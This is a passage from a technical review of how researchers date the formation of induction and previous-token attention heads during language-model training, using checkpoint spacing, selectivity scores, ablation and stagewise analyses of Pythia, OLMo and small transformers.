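Ai2 has also published *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a rerun of the beginning of OLMo 2 1B's training. It starts from the same untrained weights as the official model, and both releases include steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 so that users can compare them. Ai2 says that OLMo 2 checkpoints in general come at least every 1,000 steps. If the rerun's checkpoints are exactly 1,000 steps apart, it has none between the untrained model and 2.1 billion tokens. In that case it could supplement OLMo 1B but not replace Pythia, so it is worth checking the list of saved steps before using it.

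### The gaps in Pythia

After step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the next Pythia checkpoints are at step 1,000 (2.10 billion) and step 2,000 (4.19 billion), leaving gaps of about 1.0 and 2.1 billion tokens. The first gap is about 20 times as long as the gaps between checkpoints in the small runs of Olsson and colleagues.

Xu measures a head's selectivity, its attention to the right position divided by its average attention elsewhere. At step 512, the head that ends up as the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B had a selectivity of only 3.9. At step 1,000, the next checkpoint, the highest selectivity of any head in the model was 125. If this was the same head, its selectivity rose about thirtyfold between the two checkpoints.

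Xu found the value of 125 in a separate measurement of background noise. The main analysis used ten of Pythia's 154 checkpoints and skipped steps 1,000 and 2,000, so it first detected a group of induction heads at step 3,000, or 6.3 billion tokens. At least one head had already passed Xu's threshold of 50 by 2.1 billion tokens. A published date for when heads form may therefore be much less precise than the public checkpoints allow, so it helps to check which checkpoints a study used.

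Predictions about order suffer more from these gaps than predictions about timing. To see that a previous-token head forms before an induction head, researchers need a checkpoint after one has formed and before the other has. Suppose the delay between them is d tokens and the gap between checkpoints is g tokens, with d smaller than g. If the first head is equally likely to form anywhere in the gap, the chance that a checkpoint separates the two is

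d / g.

If one head forms 200 million tokens after the other, the chance that a checkpoint falls between them is about 20% between steps 512 and 1,000 and about 10% between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Otherwise, both heads first appear at the same checkpoint. This result is compatible with either order, so researchers should not count it as evidence that the heads form together.

### Count tokens from steps

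Published token counts are not always reliable, so multiplying the step number by the tokens per step is safer. For Pythia, step 8 comes to 16.8 million tokens and step 64 to 134 million. Xu's list of checkpoints gives half those values, 8.4 million and 67 million, although another table in the same paper has the correct 134 million. The error does not affect Xu's conclusions because no induction head forms that early, but a factor of two is as large as the gap between most of Pythia's early checkpoints.

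The same calculation probably explains a disagreement about OLMo's earliest checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues put it at 4 billion tokens, while Xu puts it at 2 billion for the 1B model. Both figures are for step 1,000, and the higher one would be correct for an OLMo model with twice as many tokens per step as the 1B model.

### Seeds and data order

A random seed determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. A head might form early in one run because the starting weights happened to favour it, or because an unusually repetitive batch of documents came at the right time. With only one run, we can't tell whether the head formed early by chance or whether such heads generally form that early.

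EleutherAI trained the models in the original Pythia suite on the same text in the same order. This helps when comparing sizes, because the data cannot cause differences between them. But if induction heads appear at the same step in six sizes, the cause could be the documents all six had just been trained on.

PolyPythias removes much of this doubt for the smaller sizes, since each new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. It reports highly consistent training dynamics across seeds and sizes, with a few outlier runs. This is reassuring about Pythia in general, but it does not show that induction heads form at the same step in every run. If one seed differs from the others, researchers also cannot tell from the seed alone whether the weights or the data order caused the difference. To separate the two, they would have to combine several sets of starting weights with several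 data orders, for example three of each in nine runs.

Ten runs are clearly better than three for testing which head forms first. If neither head had any tendency to form first, three runs would still all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but ten runs would do so only 0.2% of the time. These figures count only runs with a checkpoint between the formation of one head and the other. The ten PolyPythias runs per size have the same gaps between checkpoints as the original, so if the two heads form at nearly the same step in each run, all ten could fail to show which formed first. More seeds help with chance variation, but they don't remove the need for denser checkpoints.

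### Retraining with more checkpoints

Aoyama and colleagues chose to train their own models, based on the GPT-2 design, with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters. Each run covered one billion tokens of English web text and produced 30 checkpoints:

- at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens
- every million tokens from 1 to 9 million
- every 10 million from 10 to 90 million
- every 100 million from 100 million to 1 billion

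Training their own models also let them vary the batch and context sizes. They trained 18 configurations at 50 million parameters and seven at each of the larger sizes. The public Pythia models cannot replace these runs because they all share one batch size and one context size.

The drawback of these runs is their small scale. The 50-million-parameter model has only two layers, so it is no deeper than the toy models, although it has MLPs and learns from real text. Most configurations also have only one seed. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the configurations with two further seeds and found that the emergence points agreed closely, which is good evidence that emergence depends little on the seed in those six.

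Because these runs are short, a difference between these models and Pythia could come from the learning-rate schedule as well as from model size. The learning rate in these models rises briefly and then falls over the billion-token run. With the largest batches, the group's formula puts the emergence point at about 400 million tokens, 40% of the way through, when the learning rate is already falling. For Pythia, the same formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through.

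In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how strongly training on one token affects the loss on another, and how this influence changes as a model learns. The public checkpoints of Pythia-14M were too far apart between roughly steps 1,000 and 10,000, so they retrained the model from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. At Pythia's usual batch size, 100 steps would be about 210 million tokens. If two heads formed 200 million tokens apart, checkpoints at that spacing would show the delay about 95% of the time.

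Checkpoints this dense let Lee and colleagues see that the scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did. But the result comes from one small model. They trained it on the Pile, like the original Pythia-14M, but with the data in a different order and on different hardware, and they note that theirs is not the same training run. Their checkpoints show what happened in a similar model, whose heads may have formed at different steps or in different places, so they cannot fill the gaps between the original's checkpoints.

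In another experiment, the group trained several copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer from the same seed, so all had the same starting weights and data order. In each copy except the control, they quadrupled the loss weight of tokens that complete a repeated pattern during a different 500-step window. Since nothing else differed by design, they attribute any difference in how the heads formed solely to the timing of the change.

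That design is strong for testing cause and effect, but "strictly" slightly overstates it. Ai2 warns that its rerun of OLMo 2 1B is not identical to the original, even though it started from the official weights, because large training runs are not fully deterministic. A second control run would show how far two supposedly identical runs diverge. The comparison also covers only one set of starting weights, so researchers would need to repeat it with other seeds before treating the size of the effect as typical.

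### Matching runs to predictions

Nichani and colleagues predict that an early head comes to attend to the previous token. This prediction about location is the easiest to test with public models. The test requires checkpoints at which the head is only partly formed, but not the exact step at which it forms. Pythia's steps 256, 512 and 1,000 are the natural checkpoints to examine, and PolyPythias offers ten runs per model size in which to find a head at that stage.

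Public Pythia is also suitable for testing the prediction that models learn global bigrams before the induction circuit. It has seven checkpoints from step 1 to step 64, whereas the retrained Pythia-14M has none between the start and step 100. If models learn bigrams much earlier than they form induction heads, as the toy model of Bietti and colleagues did, the order will still be clear despite the gaps between later checkpoints.

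Measuring the delay between the formation of the previous-token head and the induction head requires retraining a model with dense checkpoints, preferably with several seeds. The test of Bietti's order that substitutes perfect previous-token attention requires the same, because it works only on a checkpoint from before the previous-token head has formed, and the right period may last a few hundred steps or less.

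To test Wang and Sato's prediction about position encodings cleanly, researchers could train two small models that differ only in the encoding. Comparing GPT-2 models, which use absolute encodings, with Pythia models, which use relative ones, would mix the effect of the encoding with many other differences. Xu's comparisons between suites have a similar problem. Xu treats Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B as differing only in their training text, but OLMo has twice as many heads per layer and a different style of architecture. OLMo and OLMoE differ in tokens per step as well as in architecture, and Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size by itself changes when the heads form.

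Some predictions can be tested without early checkpoints. Testing whether an induction head matches on one preceding token or several only requires heads that have already formed, so even OLMoE is useful for this. For testing whether induction heads continue to sharpen long after the previous-token head has levelled off, a long public run is better than a retrained one that stops at a billion tokens.

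## Scoring heads and dating their formation

Researchers score every head at each checkpoint and use the scores to date head formation. Their scoring and dating choices can shift the date by a factor of three, as they did for Pythia 1B.

### Scoring attention

The usual test input is a run of n random tokens followed by an exact copy. With random tokens, a head cannot find the right position just because the token there would fit the text. If A(i, j) is a head's attention from position i to position j, Aoyama and colleagues write the prefix-matching score as

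PS = (1/n) Σ A(i, i − n + 1), where i runs from n + 1 to 2n.

In A B C A B C, n is 3, so the score includes the attention from the second B, at position 5, to the first C, at position 3. Aoyama and colleagues use 50 random tokens, or half the context if it is shorter than 100. Putting a start-of-text token before them helps. Olsson and colleagues left it out of one test by mistake, and some heads that matched prefixes on real text then scored far too low.

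The previous-token score is the average attention to the position just before:

PT = (1/n) Σ A(i, i − 1), where i again runs from n + 1 to 2n.

Averaging both scores over the second copy gives them the same chance level. With n = 50, a head that attended equally to every available position would score 0.014 on each. If the previous-token average also covered the first copy, the same head would score 0.042 on it, because early positions have fewer tokens to attend to.

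A head that attends loosely to several recent tokens also gets a fairly high previous-token score. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) therefore measures attention to the current token, and to the tokens two to five places back, as separate patterns. Xu measures all of them only from the last position in the sequence. When Xu repeated this at five positions in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label. Averaging over many positions avoids most of this noise.

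### Selectivity and its thresholds

Xu's main score is selectivity:

S = (attention to the target) / (average attention to the other positions)

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* prints a formula for selectivity with a fixed denominator, 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets. With that denominator, selectivity could never exceed 255 on Xu's 256-token sequences, yet Xu reports values as high as 98 million. The calculation must therefore use each head's measured attention to the other positions as the denominator instead. This also explains why Xu needed 32-bit numbers for Pythia's earliest checkpoints, where the denominator was too small to represent in 16 bits.

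If a head puts a share a of its attention on one target and the rest on the other 255 positions, then

S = 255a / (1 − a)

This makes it possible to translate Xu's thresholds into shares of attention.

| Selectivity | Share of attention on the target | What Xu uses the threshold for |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5% | Assigning a head to the pattern on which it is most selective |
| 50 | 16.4% | Counting a head as part of the induction circuit |
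| 100 | 28.2% | Counting a head as part of the previous-token circuit |

The thresholds apply only to sequences of this length. In a 100-token sequence, a head would need to put 34% of its attention on the target to reach a selectivity of 50.

Labelling each head by its strongest pattern can hide induction heads. In large models, many heads are attention sinks, which place most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. This method would label it a sink, but removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test. It is better to screen every head for induction selectivity alone, as Xu does in the larger models.

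### Scoring the output

An induction head must also raise the score of the token it attends to. Logit attribution measures this from the head's own output:

c = o W_O U

Here o is the head's weighted sum of values, W_O is its output matrix, and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Aoyama and colleagues subtract the average of c's entries from each entry, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. They then keep only the positive entries and compare the correct token's entry with those of the other tokens in the test sequence. The result measures only the head's direct effect on the prediction and excludes any effect through later layers.

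Associative recall measures whether the whole model completes the pattern. Its accuracy is

AR = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = xᵢ], where i runs from n + 1 to 2n.

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, ŷᵢ is the model's top guess for it from the preceding tokens, and the bracket is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. With n = 50, even perfect induction would reach only about 98%, because the first copy gives no sign that the sequence is about to start again. Replacing the bracket with the position of xᵢ in the model's ranking of all possible tokens gives the mean rank, which falls as the model improves.

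### From a curve to a date

The simplest rule dates a head to the first checkpoint at which its score exceeds a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues instead fit three connected straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau:

score(t) ≈ b₀ + b₁t + b₂ max(0, t − k₁) + b₃ max(0, t − k₂)

The fit estimates the four coefficients and the two knots, k₁ and k₂, where the slope changes. The emergence point is k₁. Some earlier work used the steepest part of the curve instead.

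Suppose a head's score stays at zero until 100 million tokens, rises steadily to 0.8 at 300 million and then levels off. The first knot is at 100 million tokens, but a threshold of 0.4 gives a date of 200 million. If another head starts at the same time and rises half as fast, its first knot is still at 100 million, but its threshold date is 300 million. A threshold date therefore depends on both when the rise starts and how fast it is.

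When Aoyama and colleagues varied how much of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens, the slope changed clearly but the knot did not change significantly. A threshold rule would have made the heads seem to form earlier in models trained on more repetitive text.

The fitted knot is better for runs with dense checkpoints. With the public Pythia checkpoints, the whole rise may fall between two of them, and the knot could then lie almost anywhere in that gap. A threshold crossing at least lies between two known checkpoints, and reporting both checkpoints is more honest than reporting only the later one.

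Dates also vary between runs with the same settings. In the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the emergence point was between about 2% and 16%. A difference of 10% between two single runs may therefore be due only to their random seeds.

The formation date also depends on which head the curve follows. Aoyama and colleagues take the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, which dates the model's first strong induction head. Tracing the finished model's induction heads back through training can give a later date, because some heads that form early lose the induction pattern before training ends.

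### Chance scores

In a short context, a head can score well by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to be significant at the 1% level, a score had to reach 0.72 with a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with 16. Their models with these context sizes never clearly passed those levels, so the seemingly high scores were not evidence of induction heads.

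To test selectivity, Xu repeats the measurement with a randomly chosen position in place of the correct target, using 500 random draws at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints. The noise floor is the 99th percentile of these scores.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | 99th percentile, random target | Maximum, random target | Highest induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.47 | 7.33 | 125.47 |
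| 5,000 | 10.5 | 1.86 | 256.15 | 177.59 |
| 20,000 | 41.9 | 2.08 | 74.16 | 192.35 |
| 80,000 | 168 | 1.45 | 767.51 | 152.02 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 1.98 | 482.27 | 181.60 |

The 99th percentile of the chance scores stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so a single threshold can serve for all these checkpoints. The maximum is useless as a threshold because it ranges from 7 to 767 and exceeds the highest real score at three of the five checkpoints. It varies this much because a head that attends almost entirely to one position gets a very high score whenever the random draw picks that position.

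Passing the noise floor is much weaker evidence than passing Xu's threshold of 50. At the end of training, 33 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads were above the floor, but only three reached 50. The calibration also starts at step 1,000, after at least one strong induction head had formed. Anyone dating the first head should repeat the calibration on earlier checkpoints, since a head's typical attention pattern may be quite different then.

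### Removing the heads

A high score shows where a head attends, but the model might make little use of the head's output. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing the head and measuring how much worse the model performs. Xu sets the outputs of a group of heads to zero and tests the model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contains a pair A B and ends with another A, so the correct next token is B.

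The intact Pythia 1B gave B as its top prediction in 81 sequences (4.05%). Removing its three heads with selectivity of 50 or more reduced this to five sequences (0.25%), while removing three other heads from the same layers left accuracy at 4.40%. This is good evidence that the model uses the three selective heads for this task. Removing eight previous-token heads reduced accuracy to zero, as expected if the induction heads read their output.

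Accuracy fell to 0.05% without the six heads that had a selectivity of at least 30. Heads just below the threshold of 50 therefore contribute too, so the threshold is a convention rather than a natural boundary.

A single comparison with random heads can badly mislead. In a test with 11 heads, removing Xu's original random group raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Removing each of eight more random groups gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, and Xu found no consistent explanation. The lowest is almost as low as the accuracy without the three induction heads. Xu recommends at least five random groups when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign, but it seems safer to use several every time.

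Removing heads one at a time can make them look less important than they are, because the remaining heads can partly make up for the missing one. In a small model that Xu trained to retrieve code words, removing the most important of four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 60%, while removing all four cut it to 15%.

The method of removal matters especially for previous-token heads. When Olsson and colleagues removed a head, they kept the attention patterns of the other heads fixed. This isolates the head's direct effect on the prediction, but it also means that an induction head keeps attending to the right position even without its previous-token head. To see whether a previous-token head matters, researchers must let the later heads recompute their attention.

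Ablation can also reveal heads that the induction screen misses. One OLMoE head attends to earlier copies of the current token, and its induction selectivity never exceeded 1. Xu found that removing it lowered induction accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. It may belong to the alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2.

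### Dating the heads of Pythia 1B

The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B is L4H4 (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero). The values below come from Xu's main analysis. The participation ratio measures how varied the head's output is.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Induction selectivity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 512 | 1.07 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
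| 3,000 | 6.29 | 171.8 | 48.1 |
| 10,000 | 20.97 | 150.7 | 35.6 |
| 143,000 | 299.89 | 181.6 | 28.3 |

Selectivity first exceeds 50 at step 3,000, so Xu dates the head to about 6 billion tokens, although these values are consistent with any date after 1.07 billion. Because some head already scored 125 in the calibration at step 1,000, the first strong induction head in Pythia 1B most likely formed between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens.

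This range is for the model's first head to cross the threshold. Xu does not name the head that scored 125, so L4H4 may have crossed later. The lower limit is also slightly uncertain because two of Xu's results conflict. A screen of all the heads at the ten main checkpoints found none above 50 before step 3,000, but another table has one of the final three heads passing the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens. Checking every head at steps 256, 512 and 1,000 would show which is right.

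Interpolation would not have solved the problem. On logarithmic axes, a straight line between L4H4's values at 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens crosses the threshold of 50 at about 3.5 billion. By then, the model had had a head above the threshold for at least 1.4 billion tokens.

A date of 1.07 to 2.10 billion tokens also fits better with Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which gives 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia, since the rise should start somewhat before selectivity reaches 50.

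### Measures that rise earlier or later

To compute the participation ratio, Xu collects a head's output at the last position of each of the 2,000 test sequences and finds the singular values σₖ of the resulting matrix. These measure how much the outputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio is

PR = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ² / Σₘ σₘ².

PR is 1 if the head always produces the same vector, up to scale, and 10 if its outputs spread equally over ten directions. Elsewhere, the name usually refers to a slightly different count of directions, 1 / Σ pₖ².

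L4H4's participation ratio rose tenfold between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, well before its selectivity rose. Xu finds that every induction head sampled in the three models already had a high ratio by the time it crossed the selectivity threshold. For L4H4, Xu calculates that the crossing came after about 12 times as many tokens as the rise in the ratio. If L4H4 was the head that scored 125 at step 1,000, that factor falls to about four.

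The early rise in L4H4's participation ratio shows that the head's output had begun to depend on the text, but not that induction had begun. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head gave the induction target only a fifth as much attention as an average position. The participation ratio then halved before rising again. Heads in Pythia's layer 0 start training with a ratio of about 60, which later falls. The ratio may help identify heads worth watching, but it cannot be used to date when an induction head forms.

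Recall accuracy can show learning late or miss it entirely. In a 125-million-parameter model that Aoyama and colleagues trained, it rose later than the prefix-matching score, logit attribution and mean rank. Accuracy counts only the top guess, so it does not change if the correct token moves from last place, 50,257th, to second. Judged by accuracy, a model trained with a batch size of 512 seemed not to have learned the task at all, but its mean rank improved abruptly.

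The size of this delay depends on the training settings. According to the formulas that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to each measure, with a batch size of 16 and a context of 128 tokens, accuracy starts to rise after more than four times as many tokens as prefix matching does. With Pythia's settings, the difference is only about 10%. Comparing an accuracy date from one model with an attention date from another could therefore produce a large difference unrelated to the heads.

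The measures can also give conflicting results about whether induction heads exist. Aoyama and colleagues generated some training data with many repeated pairs but no other dependence between neighbouring tokens. In models trained on this data, prefix-matching scores stayed low, but logit attribution and recall were high. They don't explain this result, but suggest that the models may have found another mechanism. Another mechanism is worth looking for when recall is good but no head passes the prefix-matching test.

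### How a false order can arise

Most of these problems get worse when the aim is to find out which of two kinds of head forms first. Xu dates induction to the first checkpoint with three heads at a selectivity of 50, and previous-token attention to the first with 30 heads at a selectivity of 30. In OLMo 1B, these criteria place induction at 23 billion training tokens and previous-token attention at 117 billion.

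These dates do not show that induction heads formed before previous-token heads. At the end of training, OLMo 1B had only 11 heads that were mainly previous-token heads and had a selectivity of at least 50. A count of 30 therefore includes many weaker heads. An induction head may need only one good previous-token head, which could have formed long before the thirtieth.

Averages can mislead in the same way. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu recorded when each of the most prominent heads first reached a participation ratio of 15. The five induction heads reached it at step 840 on average, and the nine previous-token heads at step 1,556. But the earliest head of each kind reached it at step 800. The previous-token average is later because some of those heads reached it much later, as late as step 4,600.

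Unequal thresholds can reverse the measured order of formation even with one head of each kind. Xu requires a selectivity of 50 for an induction head and 100 for a previous-token head. Suppose one head of each kind starts forming at the same moment, and both rise steadily to 80% attention on their targets over a billion tokens. The induction head passes its threshold after about 205 million tokens and the previous-token head after about 350 million. The difference in thresholds alone causes this delay of nearly 150 million tokens.

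Equal thresholds are fairer but can create the opposite error. L4H4 ends training with about 42% of its attention on the induction target, while the strongest previous-token head in Pythia 1B puts almost all of its attention on the previous token. If two such heads started forming at the same time and both took a billion tokens to reach these levels, the previous-token head would pass a selectivity of 50 after about 160 million tokens and the induction head after about 390 million.

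With dense checkpoints, the first knot avoids this problem because it marks the start of the rise, whatever level the head eventually reaches. If only thresholds are practical, researchers should check that the order holds across a wide range of them before relying on it. In both cases, they should compare an induction head with the previous-token head it reads. They can find the previous-token head by removing candidates, alone and in groups, and checking whether the induction head's prefix-matching score falls.

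## Testing the predicted order of formation

Much of the evidence about order comes from one small language model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained it on text from the Pile and saved a checkpoint every ten steps, or about every million tokens. The model has two layers of eight heads each, no MLPs and about 3.4 million parameters, so its architecture resembles that of the toy models. Because its learning rate stayed constant, a change in the schedule cannot explain when its heads formed.

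Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5, without using any head scores. They estimated the local learning coefficient at successive checkpoints by letting the weights drift at random, while holding them near their current values, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. They placed the stage boundaries where the curve of this coefficient levels off, then looked for changes in the model's predictions and heads that coincided with each stage.

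Each step covered 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 102,400 tokens, which gives the token counts below.

| Stage | Last step | Tokens seen by then | Fall in loss (nats) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | 92 million | 2.33 | Predictions approach the corpus's bigram frequencies |
| LM2 | 6,500 | 666 million | 1.22 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
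| LM3 | 8,500 | 870 million | 0.18 | Previous-token scores rise in two first-layer heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | 1.74 billion | 0.40 | Those scores continue to rise, and prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | 5.12 billion | 0.34 | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries are approximate because they depend on how far apart the checkpoints are and how the curve is smoothed. The first four stages appeared in the coefficient's curve for all five seeds, so they are repeatable, but the head scores come from a single run.

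### Global bigrams before induction

Bietti and colleagues saw their toy model learn the global bigrams before the induction circuit. To look for the same order in text, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with a table of how often each token follows each other token in the training data. At a position with current token t, their bigram score is

B = −Σ q(t′ | t) log p(t′),

where q(t′ | t) is the frequency from the table, p(t′) is the probability the model gives to t′, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. They averaged this over 5,000 positions. The score is lowest when the model reproduces the table exactly.

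The average reached its minimum at about step 900, 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. At that point, the model gave the tokens in the table about 74% of the probability the table gives them (as a geometric mean, weighted by frequency). Its predictions then moved away from the table as it learned to use more than the current token. The prefix-matching scores rose in LM4, which starts at 870 million tokens, more than nine times as far into training as the bigram minimum. In this run, the model came closest to the bigram table well before its induction heads began to form.

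The group also trained a one-layer model, and its bigram score reached its minimum at the same step. Learning bigrams does not seem to depend on a second layer. This is expected, because a model can predict the next token from the current one without attention.

This confirms the prediction for one small model but gives little support to Bietti's theory in particular, because almost any theory of training would predict that the model learns the larger and simpler improvement first. The loss reductions in the table total 4.47 nats, with more than half from LM1 and about 9% from LM4.

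The order may be less clear in ordinary language models. Hoogland and colleagues used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, and they think this may have made the pause at the end of LM1 more prominent. A vocabulary of 50,000 has a hundred times as many possible token pairs, so each pair is typically much rarer.

Batch size also affects the prediction. If a model needs a fixed number of tokens to learn the bigrams, the minimum in Pythia should come between steps 32 and 64. If it needs a fixed number of steps, the minimum should come around step 900, after 1.9 billion tokens. Pythia 1B already had a strong induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, so in that case bigram learning and induction-head formation could overlap. Anyone with a table of the Pile's bigram frequencies could check this on Pythia's public checkpoints, which are dense enough in the first 64 steps to distinguish the two cases.

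### In-context unigrams before in-context bigrams

A model can also estimate frequencies from its context. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains whose transition probabilities the model had to infer from each sequence. At first, the models gave every token the same probability. They then predicted each token according to how often it had appeared in the sequence (in-context unigrams). Finally, they rapidly switched to using how often each token had followed the current one (in-context bigrams).

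In the sequence A B A C A B A, four of the seven tokens are A, two are B and one is C, so a model that uses in-context unigrams gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7 as the next token. A model that uses in-context bigrams counts only the tokens that followed the earlier copies of A. Those were B twice and C once, so it gives B 2/3 and C 1/3. It gives A, the unigram model's top prediction, a probability of 0 because A has never followed A.

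Bietti's theory gives a reason to expect the same intermediate stage. In the theory, the first gradient step trains the output matrix to raise the score of any attended token, while attention is still uniform. The model then raises the scores of all the tokens in the context, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. A period of in-context unigram prediction would therefore be a sign that the output matrix learned to copy before the heads learned where to attend.

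The stages in Hoogland and colleagues' run do not test this, because their bigram score uses frequencies from the whole corpus. The model stores those frequencies in its weights and could match them without taking account of which tokens the current text contains.

The results of Olsson and colleagues contain a slight hint of a unigram stage in models trained on natural text. Before induction heads formed, their models already predicted the 500th token of a text a little better than the 50th, although most of the benefit of context came from the first 50 or so tokens. Some of this early benefit could come from in-context unigrams, since a longer context allows a better estimate of which words the text uses. It could equally come from recognising the language or the type of document, so these results leave open whether such models go through a unigram stage.

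A test on random tokens would be more direct. Researchers could give each checkpoint sequences that contain the pair A B once, with no other repeats, and end with another A. They would then compare the model's average scores for three kinds of possible next token:

- B, which followed A earlier
- the other tokens in the sequence
- tokens that do not appear in the sequence

If every token serves equally often as B, as another token in the sequence, and as an absent token, differences in how common the tokens are in the corpus cancel out. In a unigram stage, B and the other tokens in the sequence would have similar scores, all higher than those of the absent tokens. Once the induction heads work, B should score higher than the other tokens in the sequence. Pythia's checkpoints up to step 512 are suitable for this test, and repeating it on the PolyPythias runs would show whether the result holds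 across seeds.

If no separate unigram stage appears, the stage might still be real but too weak to measure, or it might come at the same time as the bigrams. Text has strong global bigrams, which Edelman's task appears to lack, and a model that can already predict fairly well from the current token gains less from counting the tokens in the context.

### The previous-token head before the induction head

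The toy models give different orders for the two heads because Nichani and colleagues train the first layer first, while Bietti and colleagues train it last. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the previous-token scores of two first-layer heads rose during LM3 and LM4, and the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads during LM4. If we take these scores at face value, previous-token attention began first.

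The previous-token heads seem to have started forming before the induction heads, as Nichani's order predicts, but they were still developing while the induction heads formed. Nichani's algorithm finishes the first layer before it changes the second, and there is no such clean separation here. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, an Alignment Forum post about the same work, describes LM3 as the beginning of the first part of the induction circuit and LM4 as its completion. That is more accurate than saying that previous-token heads form in LM3 and induction heads in LM4.

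The stage boundaries don't determine the delay, because they come from the local learning coefficient and a head's score could have started to rise anywhere within a stage. LM3 lasted 2,000 steps, so the starts of LM3 and LM4 are about 205 million tokens apart. If the previous-token scores started to rise at the end of LM3 and the prefix-matching scores at the beginning of LM4, there was almost no delay. If the previous-token scores started to rise at the beginning of LM3 and the prefix-matching scores near the end of LM4, the delay was about a billion tokens. Fitting connected straight lines to each head's scores, as Aoyama and colleagues do, would give a much better estimate, and the checkpoints are easily close enough together for it.

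The length of the delay matters because only Nichani's order predicts a clear delay. A short delay would also fit Bietti's order, since it could be the time the previous-token head takes to become useful.

The paper's appendix describes the prefix-matching score as attention from the second A to the first A, rather than to the token after the first A. A head with a high score would then be detecting duplicate tokens, and would not be an induction head by the usual definition. This is probably an error in the description, since the paper credits the score to Olsson and colleagues. A follow-up on the same models, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), also classified the same two heads as induction heads, using the method of Elhage and colleagues. Anyone repeating the measurement should still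 check which position the code uses.

### What else previous-token attention could be for

In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient separately for each head, varying its weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The curves for different heads looked similar at first and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head in the finished model, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. The model's behaviour began to differ from that of a one-layer model around LM3, when one would expect the two layers to start working together.

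The follow-up also found that at step 8,500, when LM3 ends, the heads that would become previous-token heads and induction heads were still involved in predicting simple multigrams. These are common sequences of tokens, usually three or four long and often consecutive, which the model can memorise. The heads took on their final roles only later.

Previous-token attention may develop first for a reason that neither toy model includes. To predict the third token of a common three-token sequence, a model needs the current token and the one before it. A first-layer head that attends to the previous token can supply that earlier token without an induction head to read its output. Hoogland and colleagues found that the model got much better at predicting common three- and four-token sequences during LM2, and that some first-layer heads were already attending more to the previous token in that stage.

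In the toy models, previous-token attention helps only through the second layer. In a real model, a first-layer head's output also contributes directly to the final prediction, so its weights can have a useful gradient even if the second layer cannot match anything. Seeing the previous-token head form first is therefore weak evidence for Nichani's explanation of why it forms.

Training on artificial text in which memorising three-token sequences doesn't help prediction could separate the explanations. Researchers could generate each token from the corpus's bigram frequencies given the current token, then copy some passages from earlier in the same text. Knowing the previous token would then help mainly through induction. If previous-token heads still started to form well before induction heads, their usefulness for memorised sequences could not explain the delay, but if the delay disappeared,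 that usefulness was probably the cause. The group's one-layer model offers a quicker check. It has no later layer in which an induction head could use a previous-token head's output, so finding previous-token heads there would show that other uses are enough to produce them.

Wang and colleagues also found that in-context learning developed at different times for the two induction heads, so even in this small model there is no single time when "the" induction head formed. Researchers testing the order should pair each induction head with the previous-token heads whose output it uses, and state which pair they are dating.

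### Three models with about a billion active parameters

Xu's evidence comes from much larger models but far fewer checkpoints. The table gives the dates for all three models under the criteria described earlier, which require three induction heads but 30 previous-token heads.

| Model | Three induction heads | Thirty previous-token heads | Preceding checkpoint in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
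| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion tokens | 1.1 billion for both |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 117 billion | 10 billion for induction, 52 billion for previous-token |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion | none |

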